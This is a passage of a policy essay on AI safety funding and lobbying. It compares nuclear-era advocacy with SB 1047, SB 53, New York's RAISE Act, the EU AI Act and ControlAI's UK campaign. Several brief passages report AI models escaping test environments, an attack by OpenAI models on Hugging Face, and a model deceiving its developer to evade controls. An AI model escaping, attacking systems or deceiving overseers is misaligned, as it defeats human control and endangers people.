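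Tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as pressing legislators, directly or through the public, to support or oppose a specific bill. The definition excludes balanced research, technical advice that a committee requests in writing, and most talks with agencies about regulations. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one rich family, face a heavy tax on any grant they earmark for lobbying, but they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

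A 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without limit for its cause and do some election work, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. Many advocates therefore run both a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. Donors who want the deduction will tend to fund research and training, which is one reason AI policy has so much of both.

### Nuclear advisers and their funders

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Until then Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mainly from people who opposed a test ban, such as the physicist Edward Teller. In 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe reported that a monitoring network could detect all but fairly small underground tests. Eisenhower agreed to technical talks with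 the Soviets, and that autumn both countries stopped testing for almost three years.

Scientists on the President's Science Advisory Committee kept their access only as long as a president wanted their advice. Several opposed President Nixon's plans for missile defense, and in 1970 one of them, Richard Garwin, testified in Congress against the supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

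Private foundations gave arms-control experts a base outside government. The Carnegie Corporation, for example, paid for a Harvard study, led by the physicist Ashton Carter, of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. In November 1991 Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president attended. Within a week the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling those weapons. Carter later ran the program. Nunn was already worried after visiting Moscow following the failed coup that August and would probably have tried something anyway, but the study gave him a worked-out plan while his colleagues were paying attention.

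In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced that it would leave the field. By common estimates, it had supplied between a third and a half of the roughly $50 million that foundations spent on the field each year. An evaluation had found no clear path to its main goal of shrinking the world's stocks of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made nuclear threats just as MacArthur's grantees were looking for new money. Other foundations did not replace the lost funding. Specialists who leave a shrinking field take their government contacts with them, and a later donor cannot quickly replace those contacts.

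### The money behind AI safety

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it changed its name to reflect its work with many donors, according to its December newsletter (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about seven times what all foundations together used to spend on nuclear policy in a year.

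Grantmaking has also sped up. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million to start an institute. Speed makes sense to a donor who thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, but requiring fewer approvals means fewer people might notice a bad idea or a conflict of interest.

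A digest for grant seekers, *ai safety funder bulletin*, gives rough totals for other donors. Many of these totals are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
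| OpenAI Foundation | Its large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own funds; it also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

With a few smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. That is still more than MacArthur's share of nuclear funding when MacArthur left that field.

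The Future of Life Institute is unusual because it can fund its work from a single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu coins that it valued at about $665 million. Shiba Inu is a joke currency, and its creators had sent him about half the supply unasked. The institute no longer had to please other donors, and in 2023 it called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which most groups funded by Open Philanthropy had not done.

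Much of the next funding will probably come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's planned public offering would make that much easier. Coefficient Giving is preparing for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding" and wants groups to grow before it arrives.

Such donors grow richer when AI companies do, so an advocate who asks them to pay for a campaign against superintelligence is asking them to risk part of their own fortune. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) describes Coefficient Giving as having links to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. These ties don't prove that donors control what grantees say. Better evidence would be a group that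 softened its demands after taking the money, or a critic of Anthropic that lost its grant while similar groups kept theirs.

### From an Oxford chapter to a British laboratory

In 2014, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead wrote a chapter for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. Ord had helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Beckstead later became a leading grantmaker.

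Beckstead and Ord (2014) had little evidence for *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*. In one survey, only 29 of 100 prominent AI researchers had replied, and the median respondent gave an 8% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly. A panel of about 20 researchers had been skeptical that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Beckstead and Ord warned against taking the survey's numbers at face value and criticized the panel for not giving its reasons. They concluded that nobody could rule out the danger, and asked the government to include long-term AI risk in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future problems. The report containing their paper carried a notice that contributors' views were not government policy.

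Nine years later, in April 2023, the government went much further and announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. It chose Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, often before release.

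The chapter probably deserves little credit, since ChatGPT and a prime minister eager to lead on AI better explain the timing. But donors had spent the years in between supporting people who studied the subject, so ministers could recruit quickly. People also move back from government to grant-funded work. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, a new research organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever.

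In 2022 Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, which promised well over $100 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, collapsed that November, and grantees lost money they had already budgeted.

### Fellows and federal experts in Washington

Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since 1973. Congress had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Outside money has paid for some of the missing expertise. A 1970 law lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, usually for up to two years and sometimes while still paying them. In 2022 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with Open Philanthropy's support, began placing technology specialists in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

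Jason Matheny's career illustrates most of the steps between a donor's grant and a government decision. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a center on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, with Matheny as its director. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of the think tank RAND the next year. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, and RAND staff advised the officials writing President Biden's executive order on AI.

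The administration also set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, in November 2023. Paul Christiano, who had founded a research group with some Open Philanthropy money, became its head of AI safety. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, Robertson describes a shift away from overall safety.

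CAISI has little money. Its funding for 2026 is about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The grant to Resolution alone is more than ten times that amount. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need up to $84 million for the tasks officials have given it. One of IFP's founders, Caleb Watney, now leads Coefficient Giving's AI policy work in Washington, so the same small circle estimates the cost of the agency's work and funds research that the agency cannot afford.

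People with very different politics agree that the government lacks experts. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, blames slow hiring, uncompetitive pay, low-prestige jobs and diversity policies. It proposes a reserve of technical staff who could help the government without giving up private careers. Officials would still rely on people whose main employer is outside the government.

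### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists most of the people in the table.

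| Role | Person | Main position |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence |
| Vice chair | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Vice chair | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Vice chair | Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief |
| Members | JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Scott Bessent | Vice president, defense secretary, treasury secretary |
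| Outside advisers | Condoleezza Rice, David Sacks | Former secretary of state; venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser |

Clayton is a lawyer who has led the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). He has rejected a coordinated slowdown. Under the charter, the group is to plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture".

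The charter that the Force adopted at its first official meeting, on October 15, gives it until about mid-February 2027 to finish its work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents, and the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The Force cannot punish anyone itself, but Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped from test environments.

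The task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a successor to Eisenhower's committee, to study the risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold 2026) lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Risk-focused advocates worry about all of these, but they will have little influence on the findings. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reviewed the council's membership and found one university scientist. Most of the others were technology executives and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc Andreessen. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm. Investors who oppose most AI regulation have thus found their own route into government, which by late 2026 was working better than the fellowships.

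### Did a small network buy influence?

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through Horizon. Critics quoted in the coverage accused the network of distracting officials from present harms and of favoring rules, such as licenses, that could protect leading companies with ties to the funders. Trump's allies have since revived the attack, and Curi reports that they now target Anthropic and safety advocates associated with effective altruism.

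The critics are right that one donor has supported the think tank that writes a proposal, the fellow who explains it to a senator, and the outside expert who testifies for it. A senator who hears the same advice from all three may mistake it for independent agreement. The simplest remedy is for each to disclose the common funder.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that fellows work for the offices that host them. This answers the charge that donors give fellows orders, but donors don't need to if applicants already share their concerns. To assess whether they do, an outsider would have to compare the views of applicants, fellows and other staff in similar jobs.

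A better reply is that industry also funds fellows in Congress. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for another group of AI fellows there through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Stopping only the philanthropic fellowships would leave legislators more dependent on companies. Congress would need less help from both philanthropies and companies if it paid for its own experts again.

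It is also hard to find a decision that clearly resulted from the money. Biden's order mainly required developers to report on their largest models and safety tests, and Trump revoked it within 15 months. Some advocates blame their colleagues for seeking an order from a Democratic president instead of waiting for a bipartisan bill. They argue that the order turned many Republicans against ideas they had not previously opposed. The order's defenders reply that Congress was unlikely to act soon and that even a short-lived order made safety testing more familiar. The dispute is partly about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, since a patient bipartisan campaign is much less useful to someone who expects disaster within three years.

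### Too much research and too little advocacy

Some people inside the movement complain that its donors did not try hard enough to influence policy. By one estimate from 2025, US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. These critics say the main problem is that executives who release a model early keep much of the profit, while strangers bear much of the risk. They argue that researchers already understand this problem and that another paper will not fix it, but that a law making companies answer to an auditor, an insurer or a regulator might.

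Donors had reasons to hesitate before funding advocacy. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no consensus even on whether it would be good to speed up AI or slow it down. By 2023 he tentatively favored some policies. A campaign for the wrong law could do lasting damage, and someone talented at mathematics may be a poor lobbyist. Criticism of the donors' hesitation is more persuasive when it concerns low-risk rules, such as protection for whistleblowers.

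Donors can't determine what to do from the ratio alone, because advocates use what researchers find. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, helped conduct an independent investigation of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, which produced evidence that lobbyists could not have produced themselves.

Hiring Watney suggests that Coefficient Giving wants more influence in Washington, but its largest sums still go to other work. The four AI grants it describes in detail, to Resolution, Redwood, the research group Epoch AI and Tsimerman's institute, total about $308 million and all support research or new researchers. Under the sliding scale, a grantee that is a US charity can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Donors who want much more lobbying than that must either spread it across many charities or give up the tax deduction and fund 501(c)(4) groups.

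## Lobbying legislators for a law

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law can bind companies that would rather not comply. To get one passed, advocates have to persuade a majority of legislators, and often a governor or president who can veto it. They nearly always make concessions, which weaken the law or leave it with no effect.

### The atomic scientists and the McMahon Act

In October 1945 Congress began to consider who should control atomic energy in peacetime. A wartime advisory committee had drafted what became the May-Johnson bill, which gave sweeping powers to a part-time commission on which military officers could serve. Anyone who breached the bill's secrecy rules risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman wanted Congress to pass the bill quickly. General Groves, the head of the Manhattan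 Project, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had managed the government's wartime research, testified for it.

The project's scientists disagreed about the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer among those who found it acceptable. Many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found it unacceptable. They objected to military control of research and wanted to exchange scientific information freely now that the war was over, according to a history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge weapons plant.

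After the Franck committee's efforts through official channels failed that summer, the scientists went directly to legislators and the press. They formed associations at the project's sites, joined them in a federation in November, and traveled to Washington to explain nuclear physics to people who hadn't known about the bomb before Hiroshima. The historian Donald Strickland, quoted by the American Physical Society (APS), called this "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history".

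The bill stalled in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, got the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy with himself as chair. After weeks of hearings, he introduced a rival bill on December 20 that gave a full-time civilian commission control of atomic energy, including finished weapons. According to Atomic Archive, Groves complained that the bill had weak security and gave the military too small a role, and he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. The Senate approved the bill in June 1946, the House passed its version by 265 to 79 in July, and Truman signed the final act on August 1.

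FAS's *Our History* credits the federation's own members with an instrumental part in this. They probably deserve a good deal of credit, but White House budget officials also disliked the May-Johnson bill, because it would have given a president little control over the commission it created. There was also no atomic energy industry yet to oppose the scientists, whereas AI advocates face some of the richest companies in the world. The scientists' main opponent was instead the army, and many legislators already doubted its claim to run a civilian science in peacetime.

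The scientists failed to keep strict secrecy rules out of the law. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators tightened the bill. The final act allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on atomic secrets in order to harm the United States. The maximum in the May-Johnson bill, which had frightened scientists, was ten years in prison. The act also created a military liaison committee that could challenge the commission's decisions. Britain, a wartime partner in the project, lost access to American atomic information.

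The act did not help bring about international control of atomic energy, which was the federation's main aim. It did not slow bomb production either. The US stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950, because the civilian commission proved quite willing to build them. The scientists won a worthwhile change in who would make later decisions, but no guarantee of what those decisions would be.

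### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors included Encode Justice, a youth group, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model without a good enough safety case.

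Wiener made large concessions that August, dropping a proposed state agency, the threat of perjury charges for false safety filings, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had proposed several of the changes, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the larger technology investors, Representative Nancy Pelosi and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li remained opposed.

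Opponents argued that Congress should handle the subject and that developers can't foresee what strangers will do with their models. They were especially worried about open models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that might be liable for a stranger's alterations could decide to publish nothing, and university researchers and small firms would lose access to its work.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large models, though small specialized ones could be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. Yet the law he signed a year later uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The two texts differ much more in what they require of companies, and this probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

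### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report called for whistleblower protection and more openness about how companies develop models, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a smaller bill, to match the report. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the bill as an attempt to turn the experts' recommendations into law. This was shrewd, because Newsom could not easily veto what his own advisers had proposed.

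The bill's supporters included the Service Employees International Union, the state's independent oversight commission, Anthropic, and groups afraid of AI escaping control. Technology and business associations opposed it, mostly arguing for one national standard instead of many state ones.

The legislature weakened SB 53 further by dropping a requirement for independent audits. An early analysis for a California Assembly committee said auditors would check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Over the same months, legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people killed or seriously injured to 50, the figure in the California Assembly's September analysis. They therefore widened the definition of the danger while removing the best means of checking what companies did about it. The wider definition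 added little to companies' burden because their main duty was to publish a plan.

The definition has limits other than the number of victims. Harm doesn't count if the model only supplied information that was already public or made no material contribution, and lawful activities of the federal government are exempt, as Goodwin points out. If a poisoner used a model to find a recipe that is in any chemistry library, the deaths would not count as an AI catastrophe under the law. But the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a company can't avoid the definition by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

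SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days and let employees report dangers anonymously, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Each company writes its own framework but can be fined for breaking it, whereas before the law a company could quietly abandon an inconvenient safety policy.

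### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed a stricter bill in June 2025, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. It required safety protocols before release, yearly reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It included a clause, much like one in SB 1047, that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

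In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session, so Governor Kathy Hochul could bargain over the text of the RAISE Act after both houses had approved it. City & State (2025) reported that she opened with a near copy of SB 53 and treated it as her best offer, and that legislators at first refused. Her stated reason for seeking changes, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describes a fierce lobbying battle behind the scenes. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026.

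The legislators kept some of their bill, including the 72-hour deadline. The amended act also requires developers to disclose who owns them, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists among several differences from California's law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may prove to be the most valuable part of the act because it can tighten the details as it learns, much as the NIH amended its guidelines on recombinant DNA, though it can also loosen them.

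| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing cost | Much the same as SB 53 |
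| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit, no release if risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Safety protocol, yearly review, no release if risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; disclose owners |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
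| Liability | State could sue over harm or imminent danger | State can sue over broken duties, but the law creates no liability for the harm itself | State could sue over broken duties | Same |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original RAISE Act applied to any developer that spent enough on training. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the heavier duties now depend on revenue, with the same $500 million threshold as California's law. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell could therefore train the most capable model in the world and avoid most of the duties in both states.

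The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million penalty for a first serious violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing. Large developers might still obey the weaker laws to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit, but the fine alone would give them little reason to.

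### How "systemic risk" entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants counted as high-risk, but a general-purpose model had no single use, so most of the proposal did not apply to it. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that lobbied to close this gap.

In late 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the EU's member governments proposed extending some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, but left the hard questions to the Commission. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says this followed an intense push by large technology companies to shift responsibility onto the businesses that use their models. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for binding duties on the models' developers.

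European companies then joined the opposition. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that 150 of them signed an open letter claiming that the act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to the French AI start-up Mistral, helped initiate the letter. French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, and in November the three governments proposed that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The governments had a respectable motive, since Europe had only a few promising AI companies and the rules might have hurt those companies more than their American rivals.

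Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Developers of most general-purpose models got light duties, mainly about documentation and copyright. Heavier duties apply only to developers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such risk. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure cybersecurity. They must also report serious incidents. Supporters of regulation thus accepted narrower coverage but kept binding duties for the few models that worried them most.

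The act defines systemic risk very broadly, so a lot depended on a code of practice that would spell out how to comply. Independent experts drafted it with advice from outsiders, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and others applied to help, according to The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe’s AI Act*. In March 2025, some of the legislators who had negotiated the act protested in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that a draft had made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which they said they had never intended.

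*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported Corporate Europe Observatory's charge that large companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code, and that the US government had written to object to it. According to Dawn, EU officials denied weakening the code under pressure. Caroli and Uuk, in *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, argued against any delay, partly because the rules reflected what many companies already did. Caroli had been a policy adviser to one of the act's lead negotiators, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had lobbied for rules on general-purpose models. Their argument reassures nervous officials, but it also suggests that the rules required little that was new.

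The final code appeared on July 10, 2025. It requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also estimate when their models might exceed their highest risk tiers, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The list favored risk-focused advocates, while people who cared most about discrimination or democracy had reason to feel that the compromise had disadvantaged them.

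Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's duties are mandatory. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

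### ControlAI in the British Parliament

Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the party had introduced no such law by October 2026. It had gained a new power to make AI safety rules, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it.

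ControlAI used this broken promise to approach lawmakers. From late 2024 its staff wrote to parliamentarians they did not know, asked for meetings, explained the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and invited them to sign a short public statement. Its signatories cite experts who call the risk of extinction a global priority, say that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to deliver the regulation it promised. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs who saw the statement early warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026.

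By then, García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them introductory. About 42% of the introductory meetings were with MPs or their staff, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and a lawmaker who signed no longer risked looking eccentric.

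The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They count 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, won by about three full-time staff. Roughly 48.5% of the uncommitted politicians who took a meeting later signed. There were a little over 160 meetings, which would account for about 80 signatures at most, so many people probably signed without a briefing. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

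lgonza ranks the campaign among the fastest and cheapest of nine in recent British politics. One of the others shows what it still lacks. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which demanded a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It got 412 MPs, or 64% of the House of Commons, to sign a motion, and about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill within 18 months, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI's signatories in May included roughly 46 MPs, about 7% of the Commons. It started with a much less familiar cause, as lgonza stresses, but a small minority of MPs can't force a government to act.

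Signing the statement also does not commit a lawmaker to very much. The statement calls for regulation, while ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI industry, guardrails, and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. A minister could do much of that without restricting any developer.

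ControlAI therefore tried to move its supporters toward legislation. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page, the group had lawyers draft a full bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, and three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, and a backbencher's bill of this kind rarely becomes law without government help.

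ControlAI had spent most of its effort on backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, so the figure doesn't prove undue influence, but it does show that they heard the industry's arguments far more often than ControlAI's.

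The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centers to build one and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer interviewed in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), replied that this overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to the cost of a lawsuit from the owners but is not prohibited.

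The subject has gained prominence in Parliament. On November 19, Ben Lake, a ControlAI supporter, led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). On November 30, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must stay in control of AI and offered four nonbinding principles: control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. In the transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he attributes his new position to a letter from the AI Security Institute and talks with AI companies and other leaders. The campaign may have made it easier for him to speak.

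### Telling a useful compromise from an empty one

García Martínez advises campaigners to decide in advance which parts of a policy are essential. People disagree about which parts those are. In September 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the US Senate its minimum terms: the government, not companies, should set binding standards, independent evaluations should be compulsory, and states should remain free to go further. SB 53 does not meet the first two terms, because companies write their own frameworks and nobody has to audit them.

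*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a longer checklist from the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI. SB 53 would fill three of them by defining unacceptable harm, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. It would partly fill two more, safety evidence before release and control of models used inside the company. It would do nothing about officials' access to models, independent verification, the power to halt a release, models that anyone can download, or liability for harm. The law is thin, but California's officials now receive some information that they had no right to before.

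The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which injured nobody, is also a test of what these laws cover. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because they covered incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not in a test designed to bring out that behavior, so lawyers could argue either way about the escape. The EU's act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the escape was exempt. Britain had no reporting duty. Narrowing the definition of an incident may have been a bigger concession than the cut in fines, though few people outside the negotiations noticed the definition.

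Advocates may accept a weak bill because they have campaigned for years and want a success to show their donors. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, warns that they could support laws that do little and become known for favoring any regulation at all. He suggests adding rules for frontier AI to bills on problems that legislators already want to solve. For example, a child safety bill could go beyond checking users' ages and require tests for deception and flattery in chatbots, which are also concerns in more capable models. Such a rule is harder to bargain away than a separate chapter on catastrophic risk, because removing it would leave the bill's sponsors with nothing to show parents.

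A weak law is at worst a disappointment if legislators remain free to pass a better one. But if advocates accept a ban on stricter state laws in exchange for it, the public could end up with less protection than before.

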